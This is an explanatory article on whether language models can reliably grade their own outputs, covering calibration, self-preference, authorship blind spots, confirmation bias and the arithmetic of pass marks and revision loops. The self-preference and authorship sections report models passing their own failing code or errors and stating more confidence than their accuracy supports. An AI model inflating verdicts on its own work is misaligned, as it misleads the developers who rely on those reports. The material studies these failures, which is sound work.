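Every model in the table was more accurate at checking statements than at recalling facts, but the models made different kinds of errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as good at rejecting false statements as at accepting true ones. The GPT models were biased towards accepting statements, and more reasoning increased that bias. At medium reasoning effort, GPT 5.4 mini accepted more than half of the false statements. Extra reasoning cannot supply a fact the model never learned, such as a basketball score, but it may well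 produce a justification for accepting the statement.

The effect on precision is large. If half the statements in a batch were true, 69% of the statements GPT 5.4 accepts at low effort would be true, compared with 83% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But these averages include statements about lottery numbers, which few sources cover. Both models did better on share prices, which the media report widely.

Davidson and colleagues also found traces of the problem with updated facts. They asked models whether a song had held a particular place in the Billboard Hot 100 in a given week. The models were less likely to reject a song that had held that place the week before or after than to reject a random song from the top ten.

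### Which gap applies to a rule?

Each of these facts linked one thing to another in a single step. Davidson and colleagues left for later work the facts that require several steps, and a general rule often requires many. The factual gap applies to a rule only if the training text states the rule more or less directly. For example, many textbooks state that every metal conducts electricity, so a model may recognise this rule as true without reasoning.

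No such sentence exists for a rule induced from new data or a detection rule for a newly disclosed flaw. To grade such a rule, the model has to work out what it implies, so the task falls under the computational gap. Checking the rule is not necessarily easier than producing it, because a general rule covers cases that nobody has listed, whereas a completed sudoku contains everything needed to check it. A counterexample such as sugar is easy to check, but the grader has to find it first.

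Scoring criteria fall partly under the aesthetic gap, because a good criterion depends on what people value. So the evidence that models recognise facts better than they recall them applies fully only to the most familiar rules. This makes it less surprising that GPT-4 accepted two-thirds of the invalid rules in the ULogic test.

### Choosing among its own answers

Earlier work found little sign that models were better at judging their own answers than at producing them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested 14 models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4-turbo. Each model answered the same question several times, then chose the best of its answers. The researchers compared this choice with an answer picked at random, which measured how well the model produced answers. If the model could judge its own work, its choices should have been better than the random picks.

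Having models choose among their own answers gave a statistically significant improvement in only two of more than 50 tests, which covered mathematics, trivia, misconceptions and following instructions. GPT-4-turbo's score rose from 93.6% to 94.3% in mathematics and from 77.4% to 79.1% on TruthfulQA, while Llama 2 70B Chat's score in mathematics fell from 42.5% to 36.6%. Adding more examples to the prompt, or examples with reasoning, made little difference for the Llama 2 chat models.

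This does not prove the models had no ability to judge. Stronger models mostly improved slightly, and a model that is already right 94% of the time has little left to gain. Choosing also cannot help when all the answers are wrong, because these models had to pick one, whereas a grader with a pass mark could reject them all.

The source of the wrong answers probably explains much of the difference from the results of Davidson and colleagues, who made false statements by altering true ones. The wrong answers in the earlier experiment were the model's own, so it already found them likely. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong trivia answers with correct answers to other questions, the models chose much better. They also improved in mathematics when the researchers multiplied or divided the wrong answers by 100. A grader's success at rejecting someone else's false statements may therefore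 overstate how well it will reject its own.

### Why a calibrated score can still be useless

A pass mark for accepting answers works only if the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Alves and Vermeersch (November 2026) compared several scores in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, using 10,705 answers from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. About 81% of the answers were correct. They then calculated how many answers a system could accept without human review while keeping at least 90% or 95% of the accepted answers correct.

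| Score | AUROC | Calibration error | Accepted at 90% accuracy | Accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number the model states with its answer | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0% | 0% |
| Number the model states in a separate call, after giving reasons | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Average likelihood of the answer's tokens | 0.80 | 0.11 | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Trained score from the model's internal state | 0.88 | 0.22 | 85.5% | 62.1% |

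The stated numbers had the lowest calibration errors in the table but were almost useless for deciding what to accept. A grader that gave every answer 0.81 would be perfectly calibrated here, because 81% of the answers are correct, but its scores would not separate correct answers from wrong ones. Gemma's stated numbers came close to this. The numbers it gave with its answers took only eight different values across the whole set, and no pass mark selected a group that was 90% correct.

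The Brier score helps to separate these two qualities. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The false conductivity rule, with a grade of 0.85, would contribute 0.85², or about 0.72. The Brier score can be split into three parts:

Brier = reliability error − resolution + uncertainty

The reliability error measures poor calibration. Resolution measures how much the share of correct answers differs between high-scoring and low-scoring groups. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of correct answers. Poor calibration is easy to fix with some labelled answers, by mapping each score to a new one without changing the order of the scores. When Alves and Vermeersch did this for the score from the internal state, its calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.006. Such a mapping can't fix poor resolution,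 because the order stays the same.

The score from the internal state comes from a simple formula that the researchers fitted to the numbers inside the model after it had written an answer. Its much better results suggest that the model holds more information about its errors than it puts into a stated number. However, fitting the formula took about 75,000 labelled answers, which a developer who uses self-verification to avoid labelling does not have. Using it also requires access to the model's internals. On six other sets of questions, a developer using the formula could accept only 21% of the answers at 95% accuracy, even with a pass mark chosen on those same answers.

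The experiment has other limits. Gemma 2 2B is far weaker than current models, and more than 98% of the questions required it to find an answer in a passage. On the 164 TruthfulQA questions, the score from the internal state had an AUROC of 0.62 and the separate call had 0.66, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that reading the internal state helps with misconceptions. Alves and Vermeersch work for a consultancy that sells AI services and funded the study.

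### Confidence in newer models

Larger and newer models are often better calibrated, but not always. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.103 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and between 0.117 and 0.141 for GPT-5, depending on its reasoning effort. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model that was among Google's newest, scored 0.367. Within each generation, the larger model always scored better than the smaller one.

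GPT-5.6 Sol is much more accurate than the small open models but still overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), its stated confidence was about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence scores were also nearly all high, which left little room to set a useful pass mark. On the questions with buried evidence, it gave 118 of its 123 scored answers a confidence of 90 or more. Each group's accuracy implies that 26 of the 123 answers were wrong, 22 of them among the 118. A pass mark of 90 would therefore have sent back five answers, four of them wrong, and let through 85% of the wrong answers.

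*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) give verdicts that match their stated confidence more closely than older models from the same companies do. This makes a grader's output easier to interpret, but the verdict and the confidence come from the same model, and they can agree when both are wrong.

The most demanding recent test measured how well a model predicts its own success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis, choosing only those it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then tried to prove or disprove them. The researchers removed problems that were unclear or already solved, which left 87.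 The model's stated probabilities for these averaged 62%, which implied about 54 successes. It settled nine, or 10%, which is still a remarkable result for open conjectures.

The model's scores ranked the problems with an AUROC of 0.71, which made them more useful as a ranking than as literal probabilities. It settled four of the 17 problems to which it had given at least 75%, and five of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues attribute some of the overconfidence to the model mistaking a plausible first step for a complete proof. Predicting whether one can settle a conjecture differs from judging whether a statement is true, and nine successes are too few for a precise AUROC. Still, the ranking would have helped someone choose which problems to try first, even though the probabilities added up to six times as many solutions as the model found.

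## Why does a model accept its own mistakes?

A grader accepts some false rules because it lacks the knowledge to reject them. But models also approve mistakes they are able to catch, and researchers have offered four explanations. A grader that is the same model as the generator may make the same mistakes. It may favour its own output. It may fail to question text that appears in the conversation as its own. Or it may test a rule only on cases that fit the rule. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and they call for different remedies. For example, starting a new conversation might help a model question its own text, but it can't remove an error the model learned in training.

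### Shared errors

Whatever leads a model to write a false rule, such as a misconception, may also lead it to approve that rule. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this idea on 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their nine benchmarks were three kinds of artificial puzzle (including sudoku), two sets of maths problems, and four sets of questions about common sense and academic subjects. Each grader read a problem and an answer, reasoned in writing, and called the answer correct or incorrect. The models graded their own answers, those from other models in their family (such as Llama 3 or Qwen3), and those from other families.

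Among the 21 models with chat or reasoning training, better solvers were more accurate graders overall. But the better a model was at solving problems, the larger the share of wrong answers it accepted from itself or its own family. For answers from other families, that share fell slightly.

A stronger model can grade its own answers more accurately overall and still accept a larger share of its wrong ones, because it has few wrong answers. Suppose a weak model gets 50 of 100 problems right and, when grading itself, accepts 40 of its 50 right answers and 15 of its 50 wrong ones. Its verdicts are 75% accurate and its false-positive rate is 30%. A strong model gets 90 right and accepts 88 of them, along with 6 of its 10 wrong answers. Its verdicts are 92% accurate, but its false-positive rate is 60%.

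Lu and colleagues used verifier gain to measure how much grading helps. It is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Models gained least from grading themselves, and better solvers gained no more from it than weaker ones. Models gained most from a grader in a different model family, and they gained more when that grader was itself a good solver. Grading helped more on maths and logic problems than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

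Two further results suggest that similarity between generator and grader is part of the cause. In a comparison of 12 of the smaller models, graders accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. After reasoning training, the Qwen models solved more problems but accepted more of their own wrong answers. The grading prompt always described the answer as a student's, so the models were not reacting to being told that the answer was theirs.

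Lu and colleagues think that self-grading adds little for reasoning models because they already check their work while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of outputs from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Suppose a model initially gets 40 of 100 answers wrong and corrects 20 of them as it works. It has already missed the other 20 errors once, so it will probably miss many of them again in a second check.

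This explanation is plausible, but a keyword search is weak evidence for it. A solution that contains the word "wait" may not include a real check, and Qwen3 and DeepSeek differ from the older families in many other ways. If the explanation is right, a model that reasons at length before writing a rule may also have already discarded the versions it can recognise as false.

The best objection to the shared-errors explanation is that strong models make their mistakes on hard problems, and a wrong answer to a hard problem may fool any grader. When a strong model grades other families, many of the errors come from weaker models on easier problems and are easier to catch. The main pattern could therefore appear even if generator and grader shared no particular misunderstanding. The comparison of similar solutions does not fully answer this objection, because models that write alike may also be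 about equally capable.

Comparing models' wrong answers gives more direct evidence. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, random picks among them would match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more similar errors. These were pairs of different models, so even a grader from another company will share some of the generator's mistakes.

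A different model will not have all the same blind spots as the one that made the mistakes. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then had several models look for them. Two reviews by Claude in fresh conversations found 43% of the errors between them, while one review by Claude and one by another model found 57%. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so part of the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer and not just a different one. The study is small, and because the errors were planted, it is weak evidence about the mistakes Claude itself tends to make.

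### Self-preference

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to score its own output higher than the output deserves. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models such as GPT-4 could recognise their own summaries of news articles, and that models that were better at this favoured their own summaries more. Many people took this as evidence that models are biased judges of their own work.

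But a model that writes better summaries than its rivals should prefer its own. Later researchers dealt with this by counting only cases where the grader's own answer was worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even this is not enough, because a model that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which of two answers is right, and will then often pick the wrong one regardless of which model wrote it.

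The researchers first have a grader choose between its own wrong answer and another model's right answer. As a control, they then replace the grader's answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question, and the grader chooses again. Self-preference is the difference between the two probabilities of picking the wrong answer. If a grader gives its own wrong answers a 54% chance of being better and other models' wrong answers a 34% chance, only 20 percentage points count as self-preference.

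The researchers applied this control to reproductions of four earlier studies. The table shows some of the results, including cases where the effect survived and cases where it reversed.

| Grader | Task | Chose its own worse answer | Self-preference after the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Maths | 54% | 20 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Maths | 31% | −5 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Code | 26% | 10 points |
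| Llama 3.3 70B | Academic questions | 65% | 23 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | Academic questions | 34% | −6 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47% | −23 points |

On average, the grader's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods had measured. Half of the results were no longer statistically significant. In the repeat of the 2024 experiment on news summaries, self-preference disappeared for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Both models chose their own inferior summaries less often than other models' inferior summaries.

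The average understates the remaining bias for some models because it includes percentage reductions of more than 100%, where the effect reversed. Seven of the 11 models tested on academic questions still favoured their own wrong answers, and larger models tended to keep more of the bias.

A third model's answer might also be wrong in a more obvious way than the grader's own, which would exaggerate self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by repeating the analysis on only the cases where the grader and the third model gave the same wrong answer. The results were less precise but consistent with the main ones. This check also helps separate self-preference from shared errors, because a grader that accepts a wrong answer out of misunderstanding should accept the same answer from another model.

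The reason a grader passes a false rule affects the developer's choice of remedy. Another grader of similar ability may remove self-preference, but if the first grader was unsure, the replacement has to know more about the subject.

#### When the criteria are explicit

These experiments asked a grader to choose between two answers, but deciding whether an answer passes means judging one at a time. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested something closer to this. Twelve models judged whether individual outputs met explicit criteria, such as containing no commas or passing a particular test of a computer program. Ordinary software could check each criterion, so the correct judgment was not a matter of taste.

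The researchers measured how often a grader marked a criterion as met when the output had failed it. They divided this rate for the grader's own outputs by the rate for outputs from unrelated model families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

On the coding tests, most of the models had ratios significantly above 1. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for the open model GPT-oss-120B, and 20 for GPT-5. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two significantly so. The bias was much weaker than when the same kind of grader compared two outputs side by side, and about as strong as when it gave each output a single overall score.

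A grader can have a ratio of 20 and still reject most of its own failures. It would have that ratio if, for example, it wrongly passed 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of everyone else's. GPT-5, which had this ratio, was the most accurate grader of code in the study, with 97% of its verdicts correct.

GPT-5 is also a strong programmer, so its failures may be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues checked this by sorting the programs into four groups by how accurately all 12 models had graded them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the groups. In the easiest group, it wrongly passed none of its own code, possibly because it had no failures there. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell from 6.0 to between 1 and 2 in the two hardest groups, where the remaining difference could be due to chance.

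This control measures how hard a program is to grade for models in general, but some programs may be especially hard for the model that wrote them. If GPT-5 misreads a requirement when writing a program, it may misread it again when grading, while other models see the fault easily. The ratio would then be high because GPT-5 repeated its error, even if it had no preference for its own work. Roytburg and colleagues' comparison of identical wrong answers guards against this better, but it did not include GPT-5 as a grader.

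Pombal and colleagues also tested criteria that software can't check, using HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded on criteria such as accuracy and tone. They had no certain truth to compare with, so they used the majority verdict of five models. GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of about 4 points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11. The Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 models did not favour their own answers. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals produced more bias than criteria about accuracy, which is mildly reassuring for rules that state facts.

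#### Does the model need to know who it is?

Any remaining self-preference could come from a familiar style or from something tied to the model's identity. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) tested the role of identity by varying what GPT-4o was told about itself. The study gave the model a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked it to write either "GPT" or "Gemini" after each one. On the ChatGPT website, 98% of its choices favoured GPT. Through the programming interface, where the model wasn't told what it was, the figure was 53%, or about chance. It rose to 94% when the instructions identified the model as ChatGPT and fell to 0.2% when they identified it as Gemini.

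So one line in a prompt can create or reverse a preference for a name. But pairing names with words is very different from judging facts, and a rule usually isn't labeled with any model's name. Lehr and colleagues found similar effects when models evaluated job candidates and technology proposals, but those candidates and proposals had some connection to a named model or company.

### Authorship

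Each turn in a conversation with a chat model is marked as the user's or the model's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that chat models gave an answer a higher truth score when it appeared in the model's turn. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) asked whether placing an error in the model's turn also stops the model from correcting it, even when it can otherwise correct that error.

With an open model, a developer can write text directly into the model's turn and let the model continue from there. Tsui used this to make a model appear to have answered that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model ended its turn without correcting the mistake. When the same wrong answer appeared in the user's message, the model replied that the answer was 2, so its failure to correct its own turn did not come from an inability to do the sum.

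Tsui did this with three sets of errors. The first had 286 trivial questions with simple mistakes. The second had 1,313 maths solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a reasoning error, and the third had 448 solutions containing errors that language models had really made. The measure of the effect is the blind spot:

Blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's turn / share corrected in the user's turn)

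The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's accuracy when an error is in its own turn instead of coming from the user. If a model reaches the right answer 60% of the time when the error comes from the user and 21% of the time when it is in the model's own turn, its blind spot is 1 − 21/60, or 65%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41%.

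Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which would lower a blind spot of 64.5% to about 7%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own turn, but from 79% when "Wait" was added.

The cause is probably the text that developers use to train chat models. In five common collections of training examples, the typical response contained no words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical response contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections, the model's blind spot shrank by 76%. Models already trained to reason showed little or no blind spot.

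#### How far inserted errors can show this

Inserting the same error in both places can rule out a lack of knowledge, but the models had not made these mistakes themselves. Tsui therefore also collected errors that the tested models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so they were able to fix at least that share. Moving the other errors to a user's message was not enough, perhaps because the models did not know the right answer. So the 64.5% figure does not measure the share of a model's real mistakes that it could correct if someone else had made them.

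Besides apparent authorship, the two conditions differ in where the model starts writing. It begins a new turn after an error in the user's message, but continues a partial answer after an error in its own turn. Tsui therefore limits the conclusion to the role that text has in a conversation. The prompt didn't ask the model to check anything in either condition. A grader does get such a request, which may have some of the same effect as "Wait".

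Asking a model for a grade does not always stop it from accepting its own mistakes. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues found that ratings separated working code from failing code with an AUROC of 0.99 when the code appeared in a new conversation, but only 0.89 to 0.92 when the model rated it in the conversation that produced it.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt then either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx", sometimes added advice from a supposed second model, and asked for a final choice. The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible.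 It never changed its answer when the first answer was visible and the advice did not disagree.

Some of those changes with the answer hidden were random variation, so fewer changes are not necessarily worse. Part of the effect may also be anchoring, a bias toward any answer that is shown. The same models also gave advice that contradicted them more weight than its stated accuracy justified. A model may therefore keep a false rule if nothing challenges it and still give up a true one if a prompt criticises it.

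The strongest evidence against authorship as a major cause comes from Song's test with planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 looked for the errors both in the conversation where it had written the text and in a fresh one. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real, was 27.1% in the original conversation and 28.6% in the fresh one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The result is tentative because the fresh conversation also left out the original request and Song could not check the review records against the model's raw output. Still, it suggests that a fresh conversation alone may do little for a recent model, although it is easy to try.

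### Confirming tests

A grader can also approve a false rule because it tests the rule on the wrong cases. Psychologists have studied this in people since 1960, when Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. Participants could propose other sets of three numbers and learn whether each set fitted the rule. The rule was that the numbers increase.

Suppose someone guesses that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two". If they test 8, 10, 12 and are told "yes", they learn little, because they expected that answer. If they test 1, 2, 3 and are also told "yes", they learn that their guess is wrong, because 1, 2, 3 doesn't fit it. Wason found that people who got the rule right at the first attempt had proposed 1.79 tests that conflicted with their guess for every test that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for everyone else.

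Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave a version of this game to 11 language models, counting each Qwen3 model twice, with its reasoning mode on and off. Each model played 80 games with various hidden rules, such as "all odd" or "the middle number is the largest". A game lasted up to 45 rounds. In each round, the model guessed the rule, proposed three numbers and learned whether they fitted the hidden rule. The researchers turned each guess into a short program to check whether the proposed numbers fitted the guess.

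All 11 models proposed more tests that fitted their guess at the hidden rule than tests that conflicted with it. With reasoning mode on, about one in eight of Qwen3-32B's tests conflicted with its guess (0.14 for every fitting test). The share of games in which a model found the rule ranged from 6% (Qwen3-8B without reasoning) to 73% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Models that proposed a higher share of conflicting tests generally succeeded more often.

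#### Two remedies from psychology

The researchers then tried two instructions that had helped people. The first, "think in opposites", was to pick one property of the last test and propose numbers with the opposite property. If the last test was 8, 10, 12, the model might try odd numbers or a decreasing sequence. The second, "dual goal", was to work out two rules, called DAX and MED, where MED covers everything that DAX excludes. The answer to each test is then "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no", so every test is an example of one of the rules.

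The averages in this table come from the results for the individual models.

| Instruction | Success with reasoning | Conflicting tests per fitting test | Success without reasoning | Conflicting tests per fitting test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42% | 0.30 | 19% | 0.44 |
| Think in opposites | 55% | 0.46 | 25% | 0.50 |
| Dual goal | 57% | 0.65 | 13% | 0.46 |

Two remedies, thinking in opposites and the dual goal, raised success from 42% to an average of 56% in the six models that reasoned before answering. Jhaveri and colleagues give this as the overall improvement, but it does not hold for the other five models, which answered without reasoning. For those models, thinking in opposites helped a little and the dual goal made results worse.

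The table also shows that success at finding rules depends on more than the choice of tests. Under the standard instruction, models without reasoning proposed more conflicting tests than models with reasoning, but succeeded less than half as often. They may have been worse at thinking of new rules once a test had disproved the old one.

#### When a fitting test is the right one

In 1987, the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha objected that choosing cases that fit a guess is not necessarily a bias. Such a case can disprove a guess that is too broad, though only a case that doesn't fit can reveal that a guess is too narrow, as with "even numbers that go up by two". Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this, and most of their hidden rules were broad, which favours testing cases that don't fit.

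The objection matters for general rules, because many false ones are too broad. "Whatever dissolves in water makes it conduct electricity" predicts that sugar water conducts, so testing sugar, a case the rule covers, disproves it. Testing a substance that does not dissolve would reveal nothing, since the rule does not cover it. A grader that tests only table salt, baking soda and potassium chloride misses the error because these cases are too similar. The remedy could still help here. After testing salt, the grader could note that salt is ionic and then try a substance that dissolves but is not ionic, such as sugar.

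Some evidence suggests that models can learn this habit and apply it elsewhere. Telling reasoning models to think in opposites also helped them work out which objects switched on a machine, raising Qwen3-32B's success rate from 57% to 86%. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on tests that it had proposed under this instruction in the number game. With up to five more attempts after a wrong answer, the trained model solved 60% of one set of difficult maths problems, compared with 33% for the untrained version. The larger Qwen3-32B improved by less, and chance could explain the difference.

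In all of these tasks, an outside program gave the model accurate feedback, either on each test or on whether its solution was wrong. A model that grades its own rule has to predict those results itself.

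## What does a pass mark do to the share of correct rules?

Whatever makes a grader accept false rules, three numbers determine how common those rules are among the ones it accepts. They are the share of rules that were correct before grading (p), the true-positive rate (t) and the false-positive rate (f). Of every 100 rules, 100p are correct, and the grader accepts 100pt of these. It also accepts 100(1 − p)f false ones. Dividing the correct accepted rules by all accepted rules gives the precision:

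Precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

When GPT-4 checked its own ULogic rules, 42% of the rules were correct (p = 0.42). It passed 95% of the correct rules (t = 0.95) and 67% of the incorrect ones (f = 0.67). The precision, or share of passed rules that were correct, was therefore 0.399 / (0.399 + 0.389), or 0.51. The verifier gain (precision minus p) was nine percentage points.

When t is already high, nearly all the room for improving precision is in lowering f. If f fell to 0.1 and nothing else changed, precision would be 0.87 and the gain 45 points. If t rose to 1 and f stayed at 0.67, precision would be only 0.52. This is because grading multiplies the ratio of correct rules to false ones by t/f. The ULogic sample started with 42 correct rules to 58 false ones, a ratio of 0.72, and GPT-4's t/f of about 1.4 raised it to about 1. With f at 0.1, t/f would be 9.5 and the ratio would reach almost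 7.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives that a weaker generator also lowers precision, even if the grader's error rate stays the same. With t at 0.95 and f at 0.1, precision is 99% when 90% of the generated rules are correct, but 70% when only 20% are.

In practice, a stronger generator can also raise f, because its mistakes are harder to spot. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 models on a set of programming problems, using the problems' original tests as the grader and a more thorough set to determine which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna 7B, a small early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A developer who upgrades the generator therefore has to measure f again.

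### Drawing new rules until one passes

One way to deal with a rejected rule is to discard it and have the generator write a new one from the same prompt. On each draw, the chance of getting a correct rule that passes is a = pt. The chance of getting any rule that passes is s = pt + (1 − p)f. If the code stops at the first pass and allows N draws, the chance of ending with a correct rule is:

a + (1 − s)a + (1 − s)²a + … = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

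The factor a/s is the precision, and the other factor is the chance that at least one of N draws passes. More draws bring the product closer to the precision, but never above it. The table gives the outcomes for one prompt, using the ULogic values of p and t.

| Draws allowed | f = 0.67: correct / false / no rule | f = 0.1: correct / false / no rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% / 39% / 21% | 40% / 6% / 54% |
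| 3 | 50% / 49% / 1% | 73% / 11% / 16% |
| 10 | 51% / 49% / 0% | 87% / 13% / 0% |

Extra draws produce more false rules as well as more correct ones. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) reports the two separately, which is good practice, because counting the prompts that produced an accepted rule would treat false rules as successes too.

The effect of a retry limit depends on what the code does when no rule passes. If the code drops the prompt, it accepts fewer rules, with the same precision as before. If it keeps the last draw, it adds a rule that the grader rejected. About 10% of rejected rules are correct at the ULogic rates, and only 4% are when f is 0.1. Lu and colleagues kept the last attempt when they tested 144 generator-grader pairs. As the formula implies, verifier gain predicted the actual improvement much better with a limit of ten attempts than with a limit of three.

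The formula treats every prompt as equally difficult, whereas *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) uses a model with easy and hard tasks. Suppose that 90% of the rules for easy topics and 10% of the rules for hard topics are correct. Suppose also that there are as many easy topics as hard ones, and that t is 0.95 and f is 0.3. In a single batch, 76% of the accepted rules are correct. But most rejections come from the hard topics, so these get most of the redraws. If the code redraws until every topic has an accepted rule, 97% of the rules for easy topics and 26% of those for hard topics are correct, an average of 61%. Precision measured on one batch therefore overstates the share of correct rules in a collection that must cover every topic.

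### Grading the same rule again

Suppose a grader accepts a particular false rule 30% of the time, and its verdicts are independent of one another. If it grades the rule five times and one pass is enough, the rule fails only when all five verdicts are rejections. Its chance of passing is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If the rule needs a majority of the five, its chance is:

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.16

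A revision loop can have the same effect as accepting a rule on one pass out of five, which few developers would do deliberately. If the generator changes only the wording of a false rule, each new version gives the same claim another chance to pass. With five rewrites allowed, the grader checks the claim up to six times and has an 88% chance of accepting it.

These figures assume that the verdict varies at random. Suppose instead that the grader has misconceptions that make it accept three out of ten false rules every time, and that it always rejects the other seven. It then accepts 30% of the false rules whether it checks each rule once or five times, and whether the code requires one pass or a majority, because repetition averages out only random errors.

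Taking a majority vote can even lower precision. If the grader accepts a false rule 70% of the time, a majority of five accepts it 84% of the time. According to Iyengar, a majority vote lowers the precision that redrawing converges on exactly when it multiplies f, the acceptance rate for false rules, by more than it multiplies t, the acceptance rate for true ones.

He tested this on published verdicts from eight models that had graded answers by Llama 3.1 70B, picking one of the eight at random for each look. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight graders. Using the majority of nine looks instead of a single look raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 51% to 53% and of correct ones from 93% to 96%. The limit on precision fell for 61% of the problems, though the average stayed at about 72%. The graders' errors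 were less alike on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and nine looks cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, raising the average limit from 57% to 64%. Repeated looks by a single model would probably agree more than looks by different models, so they would help less.

### Revising over several rounds

Revision differs from redrawing because the generator starts from the old rule and can damage it as well as repair it. Let A be the share of rules that are correct now, C the chance that a correct rule stays correct through a round, and S the chance that a false rule is repaired. The correct rules after the round are those that stayed correct plus those that became correct:

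Next A = A × C + (1 − A) × S

The share stops changing when next A equals A. Solving for A gives the limit:

Limit = S / (1 − C + S)

Each round multiplies the distance to this limit by C − S. The starting share affects how long the process takes, but not the limit itself. Both cases in the table start with 70% of rules correct and repair 20% of false rules per round, and differ only in how many correct rules are spoiled.

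| Round | C = 0.95, S = 0.2 | C = 0.8, S = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 72.5% | 62% |
| 2 | 74.4% | 57.2% |
| 3 | 75.8% | 54.3% |
| 5 | 77.6% | 51.6% |
| Limit | 80% | 50% |

*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) uses the same model to argue that if repair is more likely than damage, enough rounds will leave most solutions correct. This is true, but "most" means only more than half. A generator that starts with 70% of its solutions correct could end with 55% correct, even if repair is more likely than damage.

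The more rules are correct at the start, the harder it is for revision to help. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) calculates that revision breaks even when the repair rate, S, equals the damage rate, 1 − C, multiplied by A / (1 − A), where A is the share of items correct at the start. S must exceed that value for revision to help. The multiplier is 3 when 75% of the items are correct and 19 when 95% are. At 95%, a revision that repaired every false rule would still lower the share of correct rules if it spoiled more than one correct rule in 19.

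Real models fall on both sides of this line. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had open models revise their answers to BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. The last column shows the limit, calculated with the formula from the rates in one round.

| Model | Correct before | Correct answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Correct after | Implied limit |
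|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 85.8% | 1.4% | 20.7% | 87.6% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 88.2% | 87% |

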